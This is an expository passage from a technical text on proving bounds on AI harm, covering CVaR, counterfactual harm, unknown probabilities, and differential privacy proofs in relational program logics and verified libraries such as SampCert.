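So the expected excess is at most 0.1, and the average over the worst 5% is at most 2 + 0.1/0.05 = 4, which is eight times the overall average. The proof uses ordinary Park induction and needs no lower bound.

However, the excess over t depends on the total harm of the run, so the program has to keep that total in a variable. The cost statements from earlier don't suffice because they add up harm without storing it. The bound remains valid against an adversary if the calculus takes the maximum, but an agent may need to remember how much harm it has already done to achieve a low CVaR.

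Unlike expected harm, CVaR is also not linear when policies are mixed. If a coin flip decides between the two policies in the table, the expected harm is still 1. The worst 5% of outcomes then consists of the catastrophe, with probability 0.005, and 1 unit of harm, with probability 0.045. The average harm in that 5% is (0.5 + 0.045)/0.05 = 10.9, whereas the average of the two policies' CVaRs, 20 and 1, is 10.5. Křetínský and Meggendorfer were surprised by this failure of linearity. For models with finitely many states, they can find the best policy for one CVaR requirement in polynomial time, but the problem is NP-hard when several quantities each have a CVaR requirement.

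Applying CVaR at every step, working backwards, avoids storing the total but gives a different number from the CVaR of the total. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses risk measures built this way from one-step measures, so that they stay consistent over time. Suppose 100 units of harm occur only if two independent faults, each with probability 0.1, happen one after the other. The worst 5% of complete runs average 20. In the stepwise calculation, the worst 5% of outcomes after a first fault average 100. The worst 5% at the first step also average 100, because all of them include the first fault. The stepwise figure is therefore 100, which may be too cautious to be useful.

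### Benefits that offset harm

Expectations in these logics can't be negative, for good reasons, so they can't always represent a harm H minus a benefit B. For example, if a delivery robot breaks crates but also brings medicine, one might want to bound H − B, which can be negative.

If harm can be negative, its average may not exist. For example, a program could flip a fair coin until it lands heads, then do 2ⁿ units of harm if the number of flips n is odd and 2ⁿ units of good if n is even. Each n has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the terms of the sum are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and the average doesn't exist. Negative values also break Park induction for loops, which relies on 0 ≤ I. Without that condition, one could wrongly prove that the expected harm of `while (true) {skip}` is at most −5, because its loop function leaves every X unchanged.

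Batz and colleagues suggest treating the positive and negative parts separately, which means finding an upper bound on expected harm and a lower bound on expected benefit. If the benefit B never exceeds some M and the program stops with probability 1, one can also use H + (M − B) as the post-expectation, where H is the harm, and subtract M at the end, as with a capped baseline in eRHL.

But should harm and benefit be netted at all? A policy with 10 units of each comes out the same as a policy with neither. Verscht and colleagues avoid this by keeping the quantities apart. For their robot with the goal five units away, three policies mark out the frontier of what is possible:

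| Fast moves planned | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| Last move only | 0.857 | 1.29 |
| First and last moves | 0.665 | 2.64 |
| All three moves | 0.49 | 2.81 |

None of these is better than another on both counts. Choosing the first policy with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6 gives about 0.74 and 2.1, which no policy achieves without randomizing. Verscht and colleagues find a point on the frontier by taking a weighted sum of the quantities, which is an ordinary post-expectation. The weights are an exchange rate between the goals, but the frontier lets people see the options before they commit to one. A requirement such as "maximize benefit while keeping expected harm at most 0.5" corresponds to a point on such a frontier, with harm expressed as harm avoided.

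Harms to different people raise the same difficulty. A policy that certainly harms one particular person by 1 unit has the same total expected harm as one that inflicts that harm on a person picked at random from 100. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, point out that people judge such policies very differently, and that it also matters whether the victims come from one identifiable group. Their earlier paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), had already questioned whether one should add up individual harms weighted by probability. Giving each person a separate post-expectation distinguishes the two policies, because the highest individual risk is 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

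Beckers and colleagues also discuss rules that apply a weighting function to each person's probability of harm before adding the results, since people tend to overweight some small risks and ignore others. The calculus can't apply such a function inside an average. But it can bound each person's probability, and if the weighting function is increasing, applying it to the upper bounds and adding the results gives an upper bound on the weighted sum.

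### Harm along the way

A post-expectation depends only on the program's final state. If a robot drives through a crowded ward on its way to an empty storeroom, its final position doesn't show that. The program can record what happens along the way in a variable, such as a flag that becomes 1 when the robot enters the ward or a variable that holds the highest speed so far. Verscht and colleagues' robot program uses a flag for breakdowns and a counter for time.

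A flag can even handle programs that are meant to run forever, if the loop stops when the harm occurs. Suppose a robot's probability r of hurting someone on its next trip halves after every safe trip:

```
while (hurt = 0) {
  {hurt := 1} [r] {r := r/2}
}
```

The post-expectation is [hurt = 1], and 2r works as the invariant while nobody has been hurt. One pass through the loop gives r · 1 + (1 − r) · 2 · (r/2) = 2r − r², which is at most 2r. If r starts at 0.01, the probability that the robot ever hurts anyone is at most 0.02. At least 98% of runs never end, and the calculus counts them as 0, which is right here because nobody is hurt in them. If endless runs are themselves dangerous, one can use the "liberal" version of the calculus, which handles post-expectations of at most 1. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* explains that this version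 adds the probability of never stopping to the expected value, so an endless run counts as the worst outcome.

Other requirements concern the order of events, for example that after any collision the robot must pass an inspection before its next trip. Temporal logics can state these directly, with operators such as "always" and "until". The usual way to check them is to add a small automaton that tracks the run's progress through the requirement. In a program, an extra variable can hold the automaton's state.

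None of this distinguishes the two earlier agents that do harm forever, where each step causes 2 units of harm with probability 0.01 for the first agent and 0.001 for the second. Křetínský and Meggendorfer score whole runs instead of final states, and one of their scores, the long-run average per step, is 0.02 for the first agent and 0.002 for the second. But with probability 1, a run of the first agent has a long-run average of exactly 0.02, so the worst 5% of runs score the same as the rest. CVaR on this score can therefore detect an agent that may get stuck in a harmful routine, but not one that causes a rare disaster and then carries on.

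### Unknown probabilities

If we know only the range of a probability, the worst case depends on what exactly is unknown. Suppose a robot causes 1 unit of harm if two sensor readings disagree. Each reading is 1 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

- If both readings have the same unknown probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5.
- If an adversary can set a different probability for each reading but has to do so in advance, the worst choice is 0.1 and 0.9, and they disagree with probability 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.82.
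- If the adversary sees the first reading before setting the probability of the second, they disagree with probability 0.9.

The standard rule for nondeterministic choice gives 0.9. This bound is safe in all three cases, but it is loose if the sensor has a fixed, unknown fault. In that case, it is better to make p a variable that the program never changes. The pre-expectation is then 2p(1 − p), and its supremum over the allowed range of p is 0.5.

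*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) covers the second case. Its adversary is "oblivious", meaning it fixes all its choices before any random draw. In one example, a computer keeps one of two memory pages in a fast cache. Whenever the adversary requests the other page (a miss), the computer replaces the cached page at random. An adversary that can see the cache can force a miss on all n requests, but an oblivious one causes n misses in a row with probability 1/2ⁿ.

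Information can still leak to such an adversary through the structure of the program. Suppose a program flips a coin x, reads a value y from the adversary only if x = 0, and then reads a value z from the adversary. Suppose also that the adversary's prepared list is 1, 0. If x = 1, z takes the first entry, which is 1. If x = 0, y takes the first entry and z takes the second, which is 0. So z always equals x, although the adversary never saw the coin. Chen and colleagues' logic tracks which random values may have leaked in this way.

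Often the whole description of the environment is uncertain, not just one number in it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* considers a set of theories, one of which is correct, though it isn't known which. A majority vote among the theories could ignore the correct one. The highest harm predicted by any theory can't be lower than the correct prediction, but it may come from an implausible theory. The method therefore picks the theory for which plausibility given the data times predicted harm is highest, and uses that theory's prediction as the bound.

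Suppose three theories have plausibilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and predict harm with probabilities 0.001, 0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying each plausibility by the matching harm probability gives 0.0009, 0.018 and 0.005. The second product is the largest, so the bound is the second theory's harm probability, 0.2. The weighted average would be about 0.024. If the least plausible theory is true, the probability of harm is 0.5 and the bound is too low. For independent observations from a fixed source, the theorem guarantees only that the bound is correct from some number of observations onwards, and only if the true theory had a prior probability above zero. The method treats harm as a yes-or-no event, but the underlying lemma covers any bounded non-negative function, so the method would also work with a capped expected harm, calculated for each theory by a program logic.

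### Being worse off than otherwise

All these notions of harm measure how bad the outcome is, but in ethics and law, harm often means that a person is worse off than they would otherwise have been. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the difference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it. These patients make up 10% of all those treated, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

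Their measure compares an action with a default action, here no treatment. In terms of harm functions, it is the expected value of

$$\max\bigl(0,\; H(\text{actual outcome}) - H(\text{outcome under the default})\bigr),$$

with both outcomes taken for the same person. With death as 1 unit, this gives 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Reversing the difference gives the expected benefit, 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so anyone who looks only at the net effect will miss the distinction.

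Beckers and colleagues object to the choice of default. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm, and on this measure letting half the patients die is preferable to treatment 2. They instead use a default level of wellbeing, which here is being cured, and compare each action with every alternative. By their count, treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die under it but would have lived under treatment 2 (0.2 · 0.8, if the effects are independent), while treatment 2 harms all 20% who die under it.

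The gap between 16% and 20% comes from Beckers and colleagues' definition of causation. Of the patients whom treatment 2 kills, a fifth would have died both with treatment 1 and with no treatment. If we counted only patients whom some alternative would have saved, treatment 2 would also score 16%. Beckers and colleagues count the others too, because the treatment killed them before the disease could. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition labels some harmless actions as harmful and is intractable for all but simple models. Beckers and colleagues concede that the worst-case computing time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables, but they expect practical cases to be manageable.

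Each of these definitions requires knowing what would have happened to the same person under another action. Suppose a new policy and the default each harm 10% of people by 10 units, so both have expected harm 1. If they harm the same people, nobody is worse off under the new policy and the expected counterfactual harm is 0. If they harm different people, it is 0.1 · 10 = 1. If being harmed by one is independent of being harmed by the other, it is 0.1 · 0.9 · 10 = 0.9.

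This quantity is the expected value of a gap between paired outcomes. eRHL is a relational logic, so it can express a bound on such a gap, but its judgments only assert that some coupling of the runs meets the bound. There is a coupling in which both policies harm the same people, so eRHL can prove a bound of 0 even when the policies actually harm different people. Bounds on ordinary expected harm remain valid when the proof uses the most convenient coupling, but bounds on this quantity do not.

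One can still prove a bound that holds for every pairing. If no harm exceeds 10 units, the gap max(0, H(σ₁) − H(σ₂)) is at most H(σ₁) and at most 10 − H(σ₂). Each of these limits depends on only one policy, and their expected values are 1 and 9, so the counterfactual harm is at most 1. Richens and colleagues give the corresponding bound for yes-or-no outcomes and note that an agent that uses it instead of the true value will err on the side of caution. But this bound is 0.2 for both treatments, because it depends only on how many patients die with and without them.

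To get the exact value, the program has to determine who is paired with whom. It can do this by drawing each person's relevant characteristics once and computing both outcomes from them:

```
u := uniform(1..10);
a := 10 · [u = 1];
b := 10 · [u = 1]
```

Here, a is the harm under the new policy and b is the harm under the default. With max(0, a − b) as the post-expectation, the ordinary one-program calculus gives 0. If the last line tests u = 2 instead, the result is 1. Such a program is a small structural causal model, in which each outcome is a fixed function of the action and of random background factors. Richens and colleagues state their definition of harm in this kind of model.

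Richens and colleagues prove that no harm function can reliably do without the second outcome, even if it depends on the action as well as the actual outcome. Counting a death under treatment 2 as worse than a death under treatment 1, for example, is not enough. They take a default and two other actions with the same expected utility, and construct two environments with identical outcome statistics. The first action is more harmful than the second in one environment and less harmful in the other. Any objective that depends only on the action and its outcome ranks the two actions the same way in both environments. An agent that maximises such an objective can therefore choose needless harm in at least one of them, even after being retrained there.

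The same argument covers measures of risk such as variance and CVaR, because they too depend only on outcome statistics. Richens and colleagues describe an assistant that manages Alice's investment and penalises variance. It never makes a trade that would add a guaranteed $10 to her return. Unless its risk aversion is slight, it shrinks or cancels her investment, because it treats losses from the market as if it had caused them. Their own measure, counterfactual harm, can also change decisions with little loss of benefit. In their model of the drug aripiprazole, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduces counterfactual harm by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%.

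The counterfactual outcome is easy to obtain for a robot in a simulator, because one can replay the same random numbers under the default policy, but nobody observes u for patients. The two versions of the program above give the same results in any trial that assigns each person to one policy, so choosing between them requires an assumption that the trial can't test.

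## Differential privacy as a bound on the difference between two runs

Counterfactual harm depends on what would have happened to the same person under another action, which no trial can reveal. Differential privacy starts from the similar question of how much worse off someone could be for letting a study use their data, but it compares only the distributions of results with and without that person's data. The bound doesn't depend on how the two runs relate in reality, so a program logic can prove it from the program text.

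### The definition

Publishing only totals over large groups does not protect individuals, as Dwork and Roth (2013) show in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Someone can ask a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the answers reveals whether X has the trait.

Two databases are adjacent if they are identical except that one has a single extra record. A randomised program C is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent databases D and D′ and every set E of outputs,

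$$\Pr\nolimits_C^{D}(E) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr\nolimits_C^{D'}(E) + \delta.$$

The condition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how far a probability can fall as well as how far it can rise. If δ is 0, the program is ε-private, or "purely" private. With ε = 0.1, one record can then make an output at most 10.5% more likely. Ten records can make it at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely, because each record contributes a factor of up to e^0.1.

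Pure privacy also means that an output with probability 0 on one database has probability 0 on every other, since changing one record at a time can turn any database into any other. A program without randomness therefore can't be purely private unless it gives the same output on every database.

### From privacy to expected harm

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) explains the aim of differential privacy in terms of harm. In its example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. This would have happened whether or not the study included her record, so differential privacy doesn't count it as a loss of privacy. It limits only the harm that comes from her taking part, but it covers harm "of any sort".

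To see why, let H(o) be the expected harm to Mary if the program publishes output o, whether the harm comes from insurers, employers or anyone else. These people see the output but not the database, so H is the same function in both runs. Under pure privacy,

$$\mathbb{E}_C^{D}(H) = \sum_o \Pr\nolimits_C^{D}(o)\cdot H(o) \;\le\; \sum_o e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr\nolimits_C^{D'}(o)\cdot H(o) = e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathbb{E}_C^{D'}(H).$$

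If Mary's expected harm is 5 without her record and ε is 0.1, it is at most 5.53 with her record. The bound holds for any harm function H that is never negative. It can fail for net harm, which counts good as negative harm. Suppose that without Mary's record, an output that does 10 units of harm and one that does 10 units of good are equally likely. Her expected net harm is 0, and multiplying it by e^ε still gives 0, but her record could make the harmful output slightly more likely and raise her expected net harm above 0.

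The slides for *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* use this bound to decide how much to pay volunteers. If people outside the study have an expected cost of P, participants have an expected cost of at most e^ε · P, so a payment of (e^ε − 1) · P covers the increase. For Mary, this payment is 0.53.

When δ is above 0, the harm needs a cap. If H never exceeds M, then

$$\mathbb{E}_C^{D}(H) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathbb{E}_C^{D'}(H) + \delta M.$$

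This follows from a lemma in *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning for Differential Privacy*, by Barthe, Köpf and colleagues. For discrete distributions, a bound of this form on all events is equivalent to the same bound on all functions with values from 0 to 1, and H/M is such a function. With M = 1,000 and δ = 0.00001, the extra term is 0.01, and Mary's expected harm is at most 5.54. Without a cap on harm, even a tiny δ can allow large expected harm. A program that publishes the whole database with probability 0.00001, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. If publication did 10 million units of harm, the expected harm would be 100.

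A bound on the ratio suits rare catastrophes better than a bound on total variation distance. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million without Mary's record, then with ε = 0.1 its probability with her record is at most 1.105 in a million. The total variation distance between the two runs can be almost 0.05, and a bound of that size alone would allow a probability of about 1 in 20. When the baseline is large, the ratio bound allows a larger absolute increase. With ε = 0.1, it guarantees "at most 0.2 more expected harm" only if the baseline is at most 1.9.

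Runs that never end cause a problem here too. Barthe, Köpf and colleagues describe a program that always returns the same value on one database, but on an adjacent one returns it half the time and otherwise loops forever. If only returned values count as outputs, the program satisfies the definition with ε = log 2 and δ = 0. Yet anyone who notices that it hasn't stopped knows which database it is running on. Treating "never stops" as another output fixes this, but adds the difference in stopping probabilities, here 1/2, to δ.

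### Couplings with a cost

An ordinary coupling can prove that two distributions are equal by pairing every outcome with itself. A private program's distributions on adjacent databases are usually only close, so no such coupling exists. An approximate coupling leaves room for the difference by using two joint distributions, μ_L and μ_R, instead of one. In the version of Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings*, they must meet these conditions for a relation S:

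- μ_L has the first run's distribution as its left side, and μ_R has the second run's distribution as its right side.
- Both give positive probability only to pairs that satisfy S.
- For every set F of pairs, μ_L(F) ≤ e^ε · μ_R(F) + δ.

With ε = δ = 0, this is an ordinary coupling. If S is equality, it implies differential privacy. The probability that the first run's output is in E equals the probability under μ_L that the left outcome is in E. That probability is at most e^ε times the corresponding probability under μ_R, plus δ. Since the two outcomes are always equal under μ_R, the probability under μ_R equals the probability that the second run's output is in E.

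Barthe, Köpf and colleagues built the logic apRHL on an earlier version of this idea that used a single joint distribution. apRHL is the core of CertiPriv, a 2012 framework for checking privacy proofs in the proof assistant Coq. An apRHL judgment consists of two programs, a relation R on their starting states, a relation S on their final states and parameters (ε, δ). It means that whenever the starting states satisfy R, an approximate coupling with those parameters exists for S. A program is therefore (ε, δ)-private if the judgment holds for two runs of it when R says that the input databases are adjacent and S says that the outputs are equal.

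### Adding noise and adding costs

The Laplace mechanism makes a numerical answer private by adding random noise. In the version for whole numbers, the noise is n with probability proportional to e^(−ε|n|). With ε = 0.1, its average size is about 10. Suppose the true answers on two adjacent databases are v₁ and v₂. For any published number t, the ratio of its probabilities in the two runs is

$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon|t-v_1|}}{e^{-\varepsilon|t-v_2|}} \;=\; e^{\varepsilon(|t-v_2|-|t-v_1|)} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon|v_1-v_2|}.$$

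A query is k-sensitive if one record can change its true answer by at most k. The probability of any noisy answer then changes by a factor of at most e^(kε) when one record changes. The corresponding apRHL rule lets a proof treat the noisy answers in two runs as equal if the true answers, v₁ and v₂, differ by at most k. Applying the rule adds (kε, 0) to the privacy bound.

The rule for sequences adds the privacy parameters. If the first part of a program leads from R to S with parameters (ε, δ), and the second leads from S to T with parameters (ε′, δ′), the whole program leads from R to T with parameters (ε + ε′, δ + δ′).

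We can apply both rules to the two questions about X, writing lap(ε, v) for v plus Laplace noise:

```
a := lap(0.1, number of people with the trait);
b := lap(0.1, number of people with the trait not named X)
```

1. The databases differ in one record, so each count differs by at most 1 between the runs.
2. After the first draw, a₁ = a₂, at cost 0.1.
3. After the second draw, b₁ = b₂, at a further cost of 0.1.
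4. Both published numbers are now equal in the two runs, at a total cost of 0.2.

The program is therefore 0.2-private, so if the expected harm is 5 in one run, it is at most 6.11 in the other. If the extra record belongs to X, the second draw adds no privacy loss, because the second count includes only other people. But the proof has to cover everyone, and another person with the trait affects both counts. Subtracting b from a now reveals little about X, because a difference of 1 is small compared with the noise.

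The second question can depend on the first answer, because at that point a₁ = a₂ and so the question is the same in both runs. For the same reason, any calculation on published answers adds no privacy loss as long as it doesn't use the database again.

The values of ε add up over repeated analyses. A hundred answers at 0.1 each give a total of 10, which allows the probability of an outcome to differ between the two runs by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a bound that loose doesn't guarantee much. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, complicated by the fact that privacy losses accumulate over a lifetime of analyses.

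Some differentially private programs add no noise to any number. In one of CertiPriv's examples, the connections in a graph are private, and the program lists the graph's nodes in a random order. Nodes with more remaining connections tend to come earlier, but an extra weight given to every node weakens this tendency. If two graphs differ in one connection, each round adds a small privacy loss until one end of that connection appears in the list. The program then deletes that node's connections, which makes the two graphs identical, so later rounds add no loss. The total loss is at most ε, although the program uses no standard mechanism.

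### Randomised response

Randomised response, a survey method from 1965, protects people even from the interviewer. Each person has a private bit b, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and flips a coin before answering:

```
x := coin;
if (x = 1) {y := coin} else {y := b}
```

The answer y is the true answer b half the time and a fair coin flip the other half, so it equals b with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and differs from b with probability 1/4. The interviewer can still estimate the share p of people whose true answer is yes, because the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% answer yes, the estimate of p is 30%.

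To measure privacy, we compare a run with b = 1 to a run with b = 0. The answer 1 has probability 3/4 in the first run and 1/4 in the second, and these probabilities are swapped for the answer 0. Each answer is therefore at most 3 times as likely in one run as in the other, so the program is ε-private with ε = log 3, about 1.1, and with no smaller ε. The harm bound is exact here too. If every recorded yes leads to 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 7.5 for someone whose true answer is yes, which is 3 times the 2.5 for someone whose true answer is no.

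To derive this in eRHL, Avanzini and colleagues first turn the definition of privacy into a bound on a sum. For a program that stops with probability 1, the probability of E is 1 minus the probability of its complement. The definition therefore amounts to

$$\Pr\nolimits_1(E) + e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr\nolimits_2(\text{not }E) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}+\delta.$$

The left side has one term for each run, the form for which eRHL is complete. For randomised response, the post-expectation is [y₁ ∈ E] + e^ε · [y₂ ∉ E]. The worst case, up to swapping 0 and 1, is b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and E = {1}. We couple every coin flip so that both runs see the same result and work backwards:

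- In the branch y := b, run 1 answers 1 and run 2 answers 0, which gives 1 + e^ε.
- In the branch y := coin, both runs give the same answer. If it is 1 the value is 1, and if it is 0 the value is e^ε, so the average is (1 + e^ε)/2.

Averaging over the first coin gives

$$\tfrac12\,(1+e^{\varepsilon}) + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,(1+e^{\varepsilon}) \;=\; \tfrac34\,(1+e^{\varepsilon}).$$

This is at most e^ε exactly when e^ε ≥ 3.

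apRHL cannot prove this result. Avanzini and colleagues explain that it has rules for basic mechanisms and for adding up costs, but no suitable rule for this kind of sampling. The two branches make the difficulty concrete. When both runs answer with the same coin flip, equal answers cost nothing. When both tell the truth, the answers are certain to differ, and no finite ε can make up for that. The method is private because an observer can't tell which branch produced an answer. eRHL can take the average of the branches, whereas apRHL's rule for conditionals needs a single cost that is enough for each branch separately.

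### Using only a sample of the data

The same kind of average explains why a random sample improves privacy. Suppose an (ε, δ)-private program runs on a database in which each record has survived with probability γ, independently of the others, and a blank has replaced the rest. Let P be the probability of some event when Mary's record is blank, and Q its probability when her record is present, with the other records the same in both cases. Privacy gives Q ≤ e^ε · P + δ. Her record survives with probability γ, so the probability of the event is now

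$$(1-\gamma)P + \gamma Q \;\le\; \bigl(1+\gamma(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\bigr)\cdot P + \gamma\delta.$$

The sampled program is therefore private with log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)) in place of ε and γδ in place of δ. A similar calculation covers the opposite comparison. If a program has ε = log 3 and δ = 0, running it on a 10% sample reduces the factor from 3 to 1 + 0.1 · 2 = 1.2. Mary's record can then raise an expected harm of 5 to at most 6, instead of 15.

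Avanzini and colleagues prove this in eRHL by giving both runs the same sample, apart from the record that differs. It is another result that cannot be proved in apRHL. The argument treats the original program as a black box, and developers use it widely, including for private machine learning.

### Above Threshold

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the first week in which infections exceeded some level t. The Above Threshold algorithm adds noise to the level and to each weekly count, and publishes only the number of the first week whose noisy count reaches the noisy level:

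```
T := lap(ε/2, t);
r := none; i := 1;
while (i ≤ n) {
  S := lap(ε/4, count in week i);
  if (T ≤ S and r = none) {r := i};
  i := i + 1
}
```

Each count is 1-sensitive. The level t is the same in both runs, so making T₁ = T₂ adds nothing to the privacy bound, but making the noisy counts equal adds ε/4 per week. With ε = 1 and 1,000 weeks, the bound is 250, which is too large to be useful. (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues give the looser figure nε for simple composition over n weeks.) Yet the algorithm is ε-private however many weeks it checks. Simple composition gives a larger bound than necessary because it would cover publishing all the noisy counts, while the algorithm publishes only r.

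The proof uses two more rules for Laplace noise. The first makes the noisy answers differ by any chosen whole number k, so that S₁ + k = S₂, and adds |k + v₁ − v₂| times the noise parameter to the privacy bound. In the second, both runs add the same noise, so the noisy answers differ by exactly as much as the true ones, and the bound does not increase.

It is also enough to treat each possible output i separately. If r₁ = i implies r₂ = i at cost ε, then output i is at most e^ε times as likely in run 1 as in run 2, and adding up outputs gives the same bound for every event. The proof for a given i goes as follows:

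1. Set T₁ + 1 = T₂. The true levels are equal, so this costs 1 · ε/2.
2. In the weeks before i, add the same noise in both runs, at no cost. S₂ is then at most S₁ + 1. If run 1 stays below its level, then S₂ ≤ S₁ + 1 < T₁ + 1 = T₂, so run 2 stays below its level too.
3. In week i, set S₁ + 1 = S₂. The true counts differ by at most 1, so the noisy counts have to shift by at most 2 relative to them, at a cost of at most 2 · ε/4 = ε/2. If T₁ ≤ S₁, then T₂ ≤ S₂, so run 2 also selects week i.
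4. Add the same noise in all later weeks, at no cost. They cannot change r.

The total is ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. If no week reaches the level, the first two steps are enough.

The composition theorem for privacy requires the two runs to have equal outputs after every step, but here neither the noisy levels nor the noisy counts are equal. apRHL's rule for sequences allows any relation between the two runs after each step, which makes it possible to prove the tighter bound. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues say they had long believed that this kind of logic could not handle such examples. They checked the proof in an experimental branch of EasyCrypt.

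The new rules can also handle mechanisms with parts that are not private on their own. The exponential mechanism chooses an option with a high score without revealing too much about the data behind the scores. One way to implement it is to add non-negative noise to each score and return the option with the highest result. Publishing one of these noisy scores wouldn't be private for any ε, because it can never be below the true score. But a proof that uses a similar shift for a single option shows that the whole mechanism is ε-differentially private.

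The sparse vector technique runs Above Threshold k times to find k weeks, and is kε-differentially private. Another variant publishes the noisy count S instead of the week number. Researchers thought this was private until they found errors in the proof. The coupling argument makes the problem easy to spot, because privacy would require S₁ = S₂ in week i, but the proof has already set S₁ + 1 = S₂. Hsu notes that earlier versions of the technique contained this mistake. Drawing fresh noise for the published count fixes it, and the result is 2ε-differentially private.

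### What made privacy easier to prove

Dwork points out that the best-known privacy failures, such as the identification of people in "anonymized" data from AOL and Netflix, came from inadequate definitions of privacy rather than incorrect implementations. Differential privacy gave verification researchers a stable definition to work with, although Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, lists several versions, including a newer one called Rényi differential privacy, which gives tighter bounds on the total privacy loss when analyses are combined. Expected harm has an equally exact definition once someone has chosen a harm function. But that choice depends on the application, whereas a single privacy proof covers every non-negative harm function.

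One could ask for the same kind of guarantee between two AI policies. The earlier policies A and B do 10 units of harm with probabilities 0.10 and 0.08. No outcome is more than 1.25 times as likely under A as under B, so for any non-negative harm function, the expected harm under A is at most 1.25 times that under B. For the original harm function, this bound is 1.25 · 0.8 = 1.0, which is exactly A's expected harm. But a new policy often does things the old one never did. If even one harmless outcome is possible only under the new policy, no finite ε is enough by itself, and δ must be at least the total probability of the new outcomes.

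Privacy proofs also benefit from small, reusable mechanisms. The programmer chooses the noise, so its distribution is known exactly, and one proof about Laplace noise can be reused for every program that adds it. Harm proofs have the same advantage when a program makes its own random choices. However, the probability that a robot drops a crate depends on the physical world, and somebody has to estimate it.

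*Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) singles out composition as what makes differential privacy attractive for verification. Expected harm adds up much as privacy losses do. If each of two components adds at most 0.5 units from every state in which it can start, running one after the other adds at most 1. That condition is hard to meet, because a robot that is safe with a full battery may be dangerous with an empty one. The proof then has to track how likely each battery level is. By contrast, the privacy loss from a Laplace draw depends only on how far apart the two true answers are, not on the answers themselves.

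## Verified privacy software and budgets tracked in the proof

A differential privacy proof that assumes Laplace noise doesn't guarantee privacy if the software draws noise from a different distribution, or if the proof is wrong. Both errors have happened.

### How privacy software has failed

Researchers have proposed the sparse vector technique in slightly different forms at least six times, each time with a proof of privacy. Albarghouthi and Hsu (2018) report in *Synthesizing Coupling Proofs of Differential Privacy* that only two of those proofs were correct. Report Noisy Max, which adds noise to a list of scores and publishes only the position of the highest, has also had flawed proofs. Both algorithms fit on half a page, but they are hard to get right because their privacy doesn't follow from adding up the privacy loss of each step.

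The noise is another weak point. Textbook Laplace noise is a real number, which most software approximates with a floating-point number. Floating-point numbers have limited digits and uneven gaps between them, so some published values may be possible when the true answer is 100 but impossible when it is 101, whatever noise is added. Anyone who sees such a value can tell which of the two was the true answer. De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, credit Ilya Mironov with discovering this problem in 2012 and note that researchers have since developed a series of attacks that exploit it.

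In *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic*, Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found a bug in the Laplace noise rule of EasyCrypt, a proof checker. A user had already contributed a privacy proof of Report Noisy Max that accidentally exploited the bug. EasyCrypt's users have to trust its privacy rules, because nobody has proved the implemented rules in a more basic system. The recent projects SampCert and Clutch-DP prove their rules from first principles in general-purpose proof assistants.

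### SampCert

De Medeiros and colleagues presented SampCert, a library for the proof assistant Lean, at PLDI 2025. It has more than 12,000 lines of proof and covers both the theory of privacy and the code that generates the noise.

The theory starts from a list of properties that any useful definition of privacy should have, such as that privacy losses add up and that calculations on published answers cause no further loss. The library proves mechanisms private from these properties alone. For a histogram with n bars, it gives each bar 1/n of the budget and adds up the losses. That proof takes fewer than 50 lines and works for every definition with the listed properties. De Medeiros and colleagues verified the properties for pure privacy and for zero-concentrated privacy. The latter limits the average privacy loss instead of the worst case and suits Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Verifying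 its properties took about 3,000 lines. The sparse vector technique doesn't fit the general scheme, so it has its own proof for pure privacy.

SampCert generates noise by drawing integers using exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Its theorems establish that the samplers produce exactly the Laplace or Gaussian distribution on the integers, which is more than a privacy proof needs.

SampCert can analyse the loops in the samplers without an invariant. One loop repeats a trial that succeeds with probability t until the first failure, then returns the number of trials. It can return n only after exactly n trials, so if we cut the loop off at that point, the probability of n already has its final value, (1 − t) · tⁿ⁻¹. These cut-off loops correspond to the iterates Φⁿ(0) of the weakest pre-expectation calculus, in a case where each value stops changing after finitely many steps.

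In tests with standard deviations up to 50, SampCert's verified Gaussian sampler was more than twice as fast as the implementation published by the designers of its algorithm. It is fast partly because it has two Laplace samplers, one faster for narrow noise and the other for wide noise. The proofs show that both have the same distribution, so the program can switch between them without affecting privacy. IBM's library diffprivlib is faster at small standard deviations, but it calculates some constants in floating point.

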